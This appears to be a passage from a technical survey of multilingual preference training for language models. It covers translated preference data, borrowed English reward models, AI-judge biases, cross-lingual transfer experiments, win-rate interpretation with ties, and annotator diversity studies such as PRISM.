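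If Cohere's reward model has the same bias, it preferred the Command R+ answers because they were better, even though the competing answers were translated. This seems the more likely explanation of the 91%, although a reward model may behave differently from GPT-4o. However, the cause of the preference makes little difference to the policy. Almost all the rejected answers outside English are translations, and training pushes the policy away from anything that distinguishes them from the preferred answers, including translationese, lower quality and any harmless patterns typical of Command.

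The bias is more dangerous when nobody arranges the pairs this way. If several models answer a prompt in a language with little training data, an AI judge may pick the answer that sounds most like translated English. Training on those choices would then make the policy's writing less natural while raising the judge's scores.

### Borrowing an English reward model

In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested a combination of translation and AI judging that avoids translated answers. They machine-translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had a chat model write 64 answers to each. The judge was a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preference data.

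This might work because DPO only needs the order of answers to the same prompt. The reward model may score all Danish answers too low, but that does no harm if it still ranks the better Danish answer first. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below that prompt's average became the rejected one. With an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the rejected answer would be the one scoring closest to 3.

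The researchers trained two chat models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, on English and the six other languages together. On benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning, DPO raised the average over the seven languages by 0.4 points for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya. SFT on the original answers and their translations lowered it by 6.3 points for EuroLLM and 7.5 for aya.

Translation appears to explain part of that loss. When the researchers trained EuroLLM on one language at a time, SFT on the English originals lowered its score by only 0.1 points. SFT on the translated versions lowered it by between 2.0 and 7.6 points in five of the six languages and raised it slightly in German. The benchmarks differ between languages, so the comparison isn't exact.

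The gains in chat were modest, and their size depended on the judge. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, EuroLLM beat its earlier version 54% to 58% of the time, depending on the language. With Magistral, another chat model, it won 51% to 57% of the time. The choice of judge mattered more for aya, which won in all seven languages under Qwen3.6 but lost narrowly in Danish and English under Magistral.

A borrowed reward model can also favor answers from related models. *Tower+* (2025) reports that reward models built on Gemma 2 gave overly high scores to Gemma 2's answers. Its developers decided not to use such a reward model because some of their candidate answers came from Gemma. The CroCo method avoids this bias because all 64 answers come from one model.

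For translation tasks, the Tower+ developers used corrections by professional linguists, counting each corrected translation as better than the original. Organizations that already pay for corrections can get comparisons from native speakers this way at no extra cost. The edits by GPT-4's Icelandic volunteers could have been used in the same way.

### Asking the judge five times

AI judges can be inconsistent when they rank the same answers more than once. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) collected up to 100 real users' prompts per language and had seven chat models answer them. GPT-4 then ranked the seven answers to each prompt five times, with the answers in a different order each time. The resulting dataset, Mitsu, has 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom answers always came last.

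Devine's remedy was to keep only the prompts on which the five rankings agreed best, as measured by Kendall's W. For *m* rankings of *n* answers,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

An answer's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Five identical rankings of seven answers give totals of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 35. Their average is 20, so S is 700 and W is 1. If every answer has the same total, W is 0.

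For each remaining prompt, the answer ranked best overall became the preferred one and the answer ranked worst became the rejected one. Devine used these pairs to train a multilingual chat model based on Llama 3 with ORPO, a method that trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and penalizes the rejected one. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo scores chat answers out of 10. Belebele is the reading comprehension test mentioned above.

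| Preference data | MT-Bench, six languages | Belebele, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42 | 66.4 |
| All prompts | 7.71 | 53.5 |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 | 66.2 |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 | 60.2 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 | 66.9 |

Training on a random half of the prompts gave worse results than training on the most consistent half in all six MT-Bench languages, so the improvement wasn't just due to using less data. But Devine acknowledges that the differences are small. Consistency alone also doesn't explain the Belebele scores, where the 50% set did much worse than both the larger and the smaller set. Chance differences between training runs may account for a good part of these results.

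The filter also changed the mix of languages. The most consistent quarter included 45% of the Vietnamese prompts and 44% of the Hebrew ones, but only 16% of the English and 13% of the French. A likely reason is that the seven models differed more in Vietnamese than in French, which made them easier to rank. The random half had roughly the original mix, so comparing it with the filtered prompts doesn't fully isolate the effect of consistency.

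Repeating the ranking removes some of GPT-4's random errors but none of its stable biases. With seven points for first place and one for last, GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 26.8 points out of 35 over the five rounds, compared with 21.5 for the next best model, Command R+. GPT-4 may well have been the best of the seven, but a steady preference for its own style would produce the same result, with very consistent rankings.

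### Who judged the answers for two Japanese models

Two Japanese projects show how developers now combine these substitutes. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (Preferred Networks, 2025) describes the Tokyo company's models. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) explains how LLM-jp, a research group that publishes its whole development process, trained its latest models. Both projects used SFT followed by DPO. The table covers PLaMo 2's conversational pairs and all of LLM-jp-4's pairs.

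| | PLaMo 2 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Japanese and English messages from real ChatGPT users | Mostly prompts from the SFT data |
| Answers per prompt | Seven: six from an intermediate PLaMo model, one from the SFT data | Four, all from the SFT model |
| Judge | NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model | gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI |
| Pairs | Highest and lowest score, unless they were too close | Highest and lowest score, if the best was good enough and the gap large enough |
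| Number of pairs | Not stated | 154,561 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 144,131 for the 32-billion one |
| New human comparisons | None reported | None reported |

PLaMo 2's judge is a reward model that NVIDIA trained on people's ratings of English responses, so English-speaking annotators indirectly determined which Japanese answers counted as better. Those ratings would not have taught the reward model what polite or natural Japanese is. It could only have learned this from the text used to train its underlying language model.

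For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to score answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on prompts about sensitive subjects. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored at least 7 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, to keep the model from just learning to write more. For the smaller model, about a third of the pairs came from English sources, and fewer than 1% were about safety.

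LLM-jp chose gpt-oss-120b as its judge partly for legal reasons. LLM-jp's policy excludes models whose terms restrict how their output may be used, including OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude and Llama. gpt-oss-120b also wrote most of the answers for SFT and graded them. Only answers with full marks in all five categories, including fluency, stayed in the data. DPO then rewarded the answers that gpt-oss-120b rated highest. If the model misses certain errors in Japanese, none of these steps would reveal them.

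Both projects had answers that Japanese speakers had written, and replaced many of them with answers from a language model. Preferred Networks found formatting errors and other problems in one such dataset, so it had a model write new answers and manually removed those with obvious faults, such as links to pages that did not exist. LLM-jp had gpt-oss-120b rewrite the answers in ichikara-instruction, a handwritten dataset. For a safety dataset, LLM-jp kept the original answers and had the model add only the reasoning that leads up to them.

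The finished models do well in Japanese. On a test of following precise instructions, such as answering only in hiragana, the 31-billion-parameter PLaMo 2 scored 0.677, and the next-best model in the comparison scored 0.629. On the Japanese version of MT-Bench, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the larger LLM-jp-4 model scored 7.82 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 7.33.

Neither evaluation shows how much of this is due to DPO, because both compare finished models with other developers' models, not with their own SFT versions. The models had also trained on large amounts of Japanese text, which probably matters more. Preferred Networks gives two hints about DPO's effect. It replaced poor translations in the SFT data with preferred answers from the DPO data, and says this raised benchmark scores in early experiments. It also needed two additions to the DPO loss, one to discourage overlong answers and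 one to encourage imitating the preferred answer, to keep DPO from making the model worse at certain tasks.

The closest before-and-after comparison is CroCo, which also used DPO on a model's own answers with an existing AI judge. If its results carry over to Japanese, DPO would somewhat improve chat answers and change knowledge test scores little. LLM-jp could check this with little extra work by running its existing tests on the SFT models, and a few Japanese readers could compare answers from before and after DPO.

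## What carries over from one language to another

The reward model in the CroCo experiment was trained only on English comparisons, yet its rankings of Danish answers were good enough to train on. This is an example of cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves results in another. Transfer can also happen in the policy, if training on English prompts makes a model write better bear stories in Icelandic.

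### Borrowing a reward model from another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) used summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese that people had rated good or bad. They trained a reward model on the ratings in each language, then used every reward model to improve a summarizer in each of the six languages. The summarizer was mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. For chat, they used OpenAssistant's comparisons in English, Spanish and Russian. They tried PPO and best-of-n for summaries, but only best-of-n for chat, because reinforcement learning didn't work on the chat data.

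Reward models trained in other languages generally helped. In the most successful combinations, native or advanced speakers preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT model's more than 70% of the time. Sometimes a reward model from another language did better than one trained in the target language.

A team with only English ratings could also translate them and train a reward model on the translations. Wu and colleagues tried this for all 30 pairs of different languages. With best-of-n and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the average win rate was 57.5% with translated training data and 58.8% with a reward model borrowed from another language. The difference is small, but borrowing takes less work because one reward model can serve every language.

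Surprisingly, a reward model trained on another language sometimes beats a native one. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because it is harder to exploit. A Spanish reward model may overvalue certain Spanish words, and a policy that writes Spanish can learn to repeat them. An English reward model has similar weaknesses for English words, but a Spanish policy rarely writes those. To test the idea, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from only the words in a summary. Words explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another, a difference too small to settle whether the explanation is right.

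None of the measured factors predicted which source language would work best for a given target. A reward model's accuracy on ratings in the target language barely correlated with how much it helped in that language (rank correlation 0.1). Related languages had no clear advantage either. In reinforcement learning, for example, the English summarizer gained most from the Vietnamese reward model. The best guide was how well a source language worked for other targets, because one that worked well for one target usually worked well for the rest. English was most often the best source.

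SFT data was harder to replace. When the researchers trained the SFT model on example summaries translated from another language, it did much worse. The examples in different languages came from different sources, such as news stories and how-to articles, so the translated ones often taught the wrong style. Translation errors didn't cause most of the loss, since translating the target language's own examples into the other language and back did little harm. A team that translates SFT data should check that it resembles what users will ask for.

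### English comparisons against translated ones

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with newer models. The researchers machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on two chat models with 3 billion parameters, tested on translations of RewardBench.

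| Test language | Llama 3.2, translated data | Llama 3.2, English data | Qwen2.5, translated data | Qwen2.5, English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

English data did better than Korean data in all eight comparisons. But the Korean reward models were trained on machine translations of the English data rather than on Koreans' judgements, so the results don't show that English preference data is better than preference data collected from Koreans.

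The averages also don't show a drop in chat accuracy that matters to anyone building a Chinese chat assistant. With English data, the Llama reward model's accuracy rose by 26.7 points on Chinese reasoning questions but fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on ordinary chat, close to the level of guessing. The Qwen model's chat accuracy fell by 11.1 points. Much of the reasoning category is mathematics and computer code, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on the language.

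Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to choose DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, a larger chat model. The English reward models beat the translated ones in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied with them in Chinese. In Spanish, training with the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.3 points.

### How much accuracy reward models lose outside English

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test, built by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. People checked the translations and removed items with serious errors or with ideas that make sense only in English, leaving 2,869 items per language on chat, safety and reasoning. The researchers added 800 comparisons between translations from or into German and Chinese, which professional translators had scored.

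Chat models that act as judges lost about 3% in accuracy on average compared with English, and 6% at worst. Reward models that output only a score and models trained with DPO, whose token probabilities can serve as a reward, lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average accuracy, 83.5%, and varied little between languages. A scoring model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.2%, but its accuracy ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. An average over many languages is therefore a poor guide for a team that needs only one.

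As in the Chinese results above, the models that output only a score lost the most on chat. The Llama-based model lost 20.8 points on chat and 6.6 on reasoning. Models also gave different verdicts on the same item in different languages. Gureja and colleagues compared six judges' verdicts in English and Indonesian and found weak agreement or worse on many items, most of them in chat.

The benchmark takes its right answers from the English test. If Indonesians would choose differently between two translated answers, a reward model that agreed with them would lose points. The researchers also found that better translations raised scores. GPT-4o scores 79.8% in Chinese on M-RewardBench but 72.1% on Hong and colleagues' translation of the same English test, although differences in scoring or in the version of GPT-4o may explain part of that gap.

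Newer judges lose much less. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on examples in 72 languages. They collected over 3 million examples, including human preferences, mathematics and safety questions, and had gpt-oss-120b write out a judgement of each. They kept an example only if gpt-oss-120b was right under all three conditions: entirely in English, with instructions in the example's language, and with both instructions and reasoning in that language. They also dropped examples that the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved every time. They then chose 100,000 of the remaining 441,199, favoring the hard ones, and trained Qwen3 models to imitate the judgements.

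| Judge | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no further training | 88.46 | 89.72 | 73.22 |
| The same model, trained on English judgements (R3) | 88.07 | 91.00 | 72.65 |
| The same model, trained on 72 languages (mR3) | 89.18 | 90.79 | 74.14 |
| gpt-oss-120b, the teacher | 89.05 | 90.30 | 72.15 |

The gap between English and the 23 languages is only 1.6 points for mR3, mostly because it was already 1.3 points in Qwen3 before any of this training. English-only training raised the English score and slightly lowered the other two, while training on 72 languages raised all three scores. The two training sets also differ in size and content, so language may not be the only reason for the different results.

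On IndoPref, whose correct answers come from Indonesians, mR3 beat its much larger teacher by about two points. But higher accuracy did not bring the largest gain in chat. Anugraha and colleagues used DPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model on pairs chosen by either mR3 or NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter multilingual judge. The win rate against GPT-4.1 mini over 23 languages rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 and to 47.0% with NVIDIA's judge, which had scored only 68.40 on IndoPref. The model trained with mR3 did better on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

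### Why English may be a good source

One possible reason, Wu and colleagues suggest, is that English ratings come from more and better annotators. English data also avoids translation errors, and that alone may explain Hong and colleagues' results.

Hong and colleagues propose another reason, which concerns the model. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded its internal representation of each version, a long list of numbers. They then computed

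f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅),

where the σ's, called singular values, measure how far the five representations spread along each of five directions, from largest to smallest. A value near 1 means that the model represents all five versions in almost the same way, and so has lost most of what distinguishes the languages. Training on English data changed f least from its value in the original chat model, and training on Korean data raised it most. Hong and colleagues conclude that the original model already represents each language well and that English training does the least damage. This fits the accuracy figures, but the Korean data was machine-translated, so the damage could come from poor Korean and not from Korean itself.

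English has an advantage at the judging stage too. The mR3 judges were most accurate with English instructions and English reasoning, even when the answers were in another language. Training narrowed the difference, and the trained models judged better when reasoning in the target language than the untrained models had when reasoning in English.

Such transfer requires a model that can already handle the target language. Wu and colleagues tested only languages with a fair amount of training data, and they expect less transfer on questions that depend on culture. A reward model trained on English comparisons also has to rely on its base model to recognize natural Icelandic, as PLaMo 2's judge did with Japanese.

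### Training a policy on one, five or 23 languages

The most detailed study of transfer in the policy is the training experiment for which Dang and colleagues built the preference pairs described in the previous section. They began with Aya 23 8B because it had been through SFT in 23 languages but had no preference training, so any change had to come from this stage. They trained it on four mixtures:

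- English only, with 50,000 prompts
- English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each
- all 23 languages, with about 2,200 prompts each, or 50,000 in total
- all 23 languages, with 10,000 prompts each, or 230,000 in total

They trained on each mixture once with DPO and once with RLOO. For DPO, they used the ready-made pairs. For RLOO, they used only the prompts, sampled two new responses to each, and scored them with the same Cohere reward model that had ranked the pairs. That reward model was multilingual, so "English only" refers only to the policy's training.

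GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya 23 on 200 prompts per language, with ties allowed. The table gives the averages over all 23 languages, in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Training | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses | Wins among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 43.3 | 40.6 | 2.7 | 51.6 |
| DPO, 5 languages | 43.8 | 39.1 | 4.7 | 52.8 |
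| DPO, 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 | 37.1 | 9.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 | 39.0 | 11.2 | 56.3 |
| RLOO, English only | 46.4 | 38.9 | 7.5 | 54.4 |
| RLOO, 5 languages | 54.4 | 35.8 | 18.6 | 60.3 |
| RLOO, 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 54.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 58.7 |
| RLOO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 53.4 | 37.0 | 16.4 | 59.1 |

English prompts alone helped a little. With RLOO, spreading the same number of prompts over five languages more than doubled the net gain, and using all 23 added nothing. DPO gained the most with all 23 languages but still did worse than RLOO.

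The clearest evidence of transfer comes from languages absent from the training data. After RLOO on English only, the model won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%. After RLOO on five languages, it won 54.9% in the remaining 18 and lost 35.5%. That is as good as its average over all 23, so the five training languages had no visible advantage over the rest. With DPO, the corresponding win rates were 42.9% and 43.3%, so the four extra languages made almost no difference. Dang and colleagues think training on fresh responses helps a model generalize beyond its training prompts.

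Aya 23 had already been trained on all of these languages, so they were new only to the preference stage. Dang and colleagues say the five training languages cover a range of scripts, but all five use the Latin alphabet. If the gains carried over to Arabic, Hindi and Korean, they crossed a larger gap between scripts than the paper suggests. Readers can't check whether they did, because the paper gives results for individual languages only for the largest mixture.

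Summaries of news articles in 15 languages improved more. RLOO's win rate was 58.0% with English only, 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with 23 languages and 50,000 prompts. DPO's highest win rate was 56.7%, even though its summaries were much longer (234 tokens on average for the best DPO model, 171 for the best RLOO model and 138 for the original). Accuracy on a multilingual test of general knowledge barely changed, going from 48.2% to 48.5% with DPO and to 48.0% with RLOO.

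### Reading win rates with ties

If the judge can declare a tie, a model can improve and still have a win rate below 50%. After RLOO on English only, the model won more comparisons than it lost (46.4% to 38.9%, with 14.7% tied), so it had improved.

There are two simple ways to take ties into account. One is to subtract losses from wins, which for RLOO on five languages gives a net gain of 18.6 points (54.4 minus 35.8). The other is to leave out the ties and calculate the share of the remaining comparisons that the model won, which is 54.4 / (54.4 + 35.8), or 60%. This second figure can be compared with win rates from tests that don't allow ties.

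The choice can reverse a conclusion. These are the DPO results on the English test prompts:

| DPO training | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 52.0 | 33.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 languages | 50.5 | 28.5 | 22.0 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 44.5 | 36.5 | 8.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 57.5 | 31.0 | 26.5 |

Adding four languages slightly reduced the model's wins in English but reduced its losses more, so its net result improved.

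DPO's English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when its 50,000 training examples were spread over 23 languages, and the net figure fell too. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that languages interfere with one another under DPO. A simpler explanation is that only about 2,200 of the examples were still in English. The largest mixture also covers 23 languages but has 10,000 English examples, and it gave the best English result of all. Chance could also have played a part, because with 200 prompts the net figure has a standard error of about 6 points. RLOO's English win rate rose from 47.5% to 53.0% with the same change of mixture.

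A high average win rate against other companies' models can also be misleading. The model from the largest RLOO run beat Llama 3 8B Instruct in 72.4% of comparisons over the 23 languages, but the original Aya 23 had already won 66.6%. In English, the new model won only 37.5% and lost 59.0%.

### Why the largest RLOO run declined

Dang and colleagues trained every model for up to two passes through its data and reported the best version. In seven of the eight runs, the best version was the last one. The exception was RLOO on 230,000 prompts, which got much worse after half a pass, so its figures in the tables come from before the decline.

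The researchers suspect over-optimization. Other work had shown that people can get around a chat model's safety training by writing in a language with little training data. Reward models usually start out as language models, so they may have similar weaknesses, and a run with more languages and more prompts gives the policy more chances to exploit them. M-RewardBench shows that many reward models are weaker outside English, which makes this explanation plausible. On ordinary responses, though, Cohere's reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about as often in other languages as in English. If it had such weaknesses, they must have been in the kind of unusual text that a policy learns to produce during training.

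The length of the run could also explain the decline. Half a pass through 230,000 prompts is 115,000 prompts, while the other RLOO runs ended after two passes through 50,000, or 100,000 in total. Those runs may have stopped before a decline would have begun. The smaller 23-language run covered the same languages without declining, so the number of languages can't be the whole cause. A third pass through the 50,000 prompts would help to separate these explanations, as would scoring the responses with a second reward model.

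### Limits of the experiment

All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. Some runs took five days on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and Dang and colleagues did not have the resources to try larger models. The non-English training prompts were machine translations of conversations that mostly came from Western users.

The test prompts were also translations, which professionals had corrected in only five languages. The test set left out prompts that referred to a particular culture or place, where transfer from English is most likely to fail. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge, so the results depend on how reliable it is in each language. The experiment is good evidence that general helpfulness carries over between languages a model can already use, but it doesn't test whether a Turkish speaker would notice the difference.

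### Newer algorithms for several languages

Researchers have since changed the training method itself to suit several languages. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, argue that DPO treats equal reward gaps as equally meaningful, even though they may not be. Some languages need more tokens than others to express the same thing, which affects the probability of a whole response. Their method drops the starting model from the DPO loss and adds a ratio that is meant to measure confidence:

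loss = −log σ(β × (log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) + α × log π(y_w | x) / log π(y_l | x)).

The CAPO paper says that the ratio grows as the model favors the preferred response more strongly. But logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the ratio in the printed formula shrinks instead. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, the ratio is 0.8. If the two values are swapped, it is 1.25. For most pairs the ratio will be close to 1, and with α at 2 this adds about 2 inside the σ. That alone lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 on a pair where the model has no preference, before it has learned anything, so CAPO's lower training loss is not evidence that it learns better.

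Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on only 800 pairs, each made up of a machine translation and a person's correction of it. The average MT-Bench score across seven languages rose modestly, from 7.03 before training to 7.09 with DPO and 7.40 with CAPO. In French, Spanish and Japanese, which were not in the training data, CAPO raised the average from 6.86 to 7.22. In German, which was in the training data, the score fell from 7.43 to 7.07 with CAPO. The test used 80 prompts per language, which is too few to conclude much about any single language.

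Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, question whether English is always the best source. Their example is a question about Greek etiquette, for which the model repeated a common misconception in Chinese and English but got the answer right in Arabic. In ordinary GRPO, all the responses to a question are in the same language. Their method, LRPO, keeps some responses in the question's own language and lets a "router" choose languages for the others:

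probability of language ℓ ∝ e^((A(topic, ℓ) + B(region, ℓ)) / τ).

A and B are tables of scores, and τ controls how strongly the router favors the languages with the highest scores. Every few training steps, the scores move towards the average reward each language has earned for that topic or region. The router still picks the other languages occasionally, in case one of them has become more useful.

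The reward measures how similar a response is to a reference answer, and it is zero if the response is in the wrong language. Equivalent sentences get higher similarity scores in some language pairs than in others, so the researchers correct for this first. The reward doesn't use human preferences, so LRPO is related to RLHF but is not a form of it.

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average over five tests rose from 28.64 to 30.42 with GRPO and to 32.15 with LRPO. About two thirds of LRPO's lead comes from a single mathematics test. In languages that were not in the training data, LRPO scored 19.08, slightly below GRPO's 19.44, so its advantage did not carry over. For Llama 3.2 1B, LRPO led by only 0.11 points overall.

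A third method ranks responses across languages. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) translates an English comparison and combines both versions into a ranking of four responses. If the comparison is between a charming story and a dry one, and the request is in Swahili, the charming Swahili story ranks first, followed by the charming English one, the dry Swahili one and the dry English one. The model learns to answer in the right language, and also that a good answer in the wrong language is better than a bad one in the right language.

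The loss, apart from an added term for imitating the best response in the target language, is

sum over all six pairs of Δ × (−log σ(s_i − s_j)),

where s is β times the log-ratio between the policy and the starting model, and i is the higher-ranked response. Each term is an ordinary DPO loss, and the weight Δ depends on the positions of the two responses in the ranking. When the researchers gave all pairs the same weight, results dropped noticeably and the model drifted back towards English.

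They translated 3,000 comparisons into each of five languages and used 90% of them for training. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained Llama 3 8B model to its SFT version, after a correction for length.

| Training | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO | 60.24 | 59.24 | 64.97 | 46.23 | 34.77 |
| Cross-lingual ranking | 62.45 | 67.97 | 68.45 | 61.84 | 53.86 |

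Both methods used the same English and translated comparisons, so the improvement comes from how the ranking combines them. The ranking takes more computation because the model processes four responses at each step instead of two.

DPO may make a model worse in languages with little training data. In both Swahili and Bengali, the judge preferred the SFT model to the DPO model. With the older Llama 2 7B, even the ranking method fell short of the SFT model, at 44.07% in Swahili and 37.52% in Bengali. Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to unstable training when a model is weak in the language. Before committing to full preference training, a team could train on a few hundred comparisons and have native speakers compare the result with the SFT model.

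## What changes when the annotators change

OpenAI's early tests suggested that one group's comparisons can help train models that also suit people outside that group. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also asked a new team, which had produced no training data, to judge the finished models. This team preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did.

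The results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence about people who want something different from an assistant. Both teams came from the same vendors, and the requests were almost all in English and mostly for things like short texts and lists of ideas, where values seldom matter. GPT-3 was also easy to beat, since it often failed to answer at all. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and ask for work on requests where people disagree. They couldn't identify many of these from their own data, because only one annotator judged most of the comparisons.

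According to "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the data, the researchers through the instructions they gave annotators and the customers through their prompts. The first customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees and was skewed towards their networks. New annotators who follow the same instructions on the same prompts can therefore change only part of the result.

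### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) deliberately looked for disagreement in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They used Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The sample included groups in the United Kingdom and the United States matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, with a target of at least 300 people in each. They also ran 33 smaller studies in other countries so that no region would dominate the rest of the sample.

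Participants first answered a survey about themselves and about how a chat model should behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the model they rated highest. They had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, whereas OpenAI had written detailed ones. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated answers.

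In the survey, people largely agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides.

Different people also brought up different topics. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. But most topics were brought up by all kinds of people. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed when people asked the same question.

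The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose seven places among participants born in Africa, and a Llama model of the same size fell seven places in Asia. Some of this is probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were nearly level, and at most 900 people represented all the countries outside the two census samples. The ranking also depended on the topic. One small open model did well in controversial conversations and poorly in ordinary ones.

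The researchers then simulated a few people choosing a model for everyone. They let a random group pick its favorite and measured how well that model suited the whole American sample. Groups of 10 made worse choices than groups of 100, and 100 men made worse choices than 100 people drawn from the full sample. When 100 white participants chose, the average for the whole sample was slightly better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

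No model won a majority. Against three randomly chosen rivals, the most popular model would be the favorite in 45% of opening rounds, well above the 25% expected by chance. The lack of a majority winner doesn't necessarily reflect a conflict of values, because any model sometimes writes a weak answer.

PRISM covers many countries but hardly any languages. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Each answer was limited to about 50 words, which left little room for differences in depth or structure.

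### Nobody can choose an answer they don't see

A varied group of annotators is of limited use if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, annotators who wanted a religious one can only pick the best of those, and the reward model never learns of their preference.

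To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers in a local language. All four came from Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's ordinary answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a middle position.

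Most of the requests concerned values on one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance. A participant's score on each scale was the average of their choices, each counted as 0 for one end, 1 for the other or 0.5 for the middle.

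The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive. People's scores varied much more, and only 41% fell within the models' range. This figure compares positions on the two scales, so it doesn't mean that people liked 41% of the models' answers.

People often liked the ordinary Llama answer best. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The main analysis reasonably leaves these choices out, because the ordinary answer was usually at the same end of the scale as one of the others and would have skewed the results. But this leaves little data per person. If the requests were split evenly between the two scales, an American's score on each rests on only about three choices. Someone who made three choices at random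 would score at most a third or at least two thirds about 74% of the time, so some of the apparent variety in people's values is probably chance.

The survey's other main finding was that countries barely differed. People within each country varied a lot, but the distributions looked similar in all five. Countries do differ on the same two scales in the World Values Survey, but its questions cover subjects like God and abortion, and wedding toasts may not bring out the same differences.

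### Asking for four contrasting answers

The usual way to get several answers is to sample them independently, and this rarely produced the missing kinds. Averaged over the models, a set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer for only 15% of requests. If every request were alike, each answer would have a probability *p* of being traditional, and

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.15,

which gives a *p* of about 4%. Reaching 60% this way would take 23 answers per request. In reality it would take more, since some requests hardly ever get a traditional answer. Annotators can't read that many.

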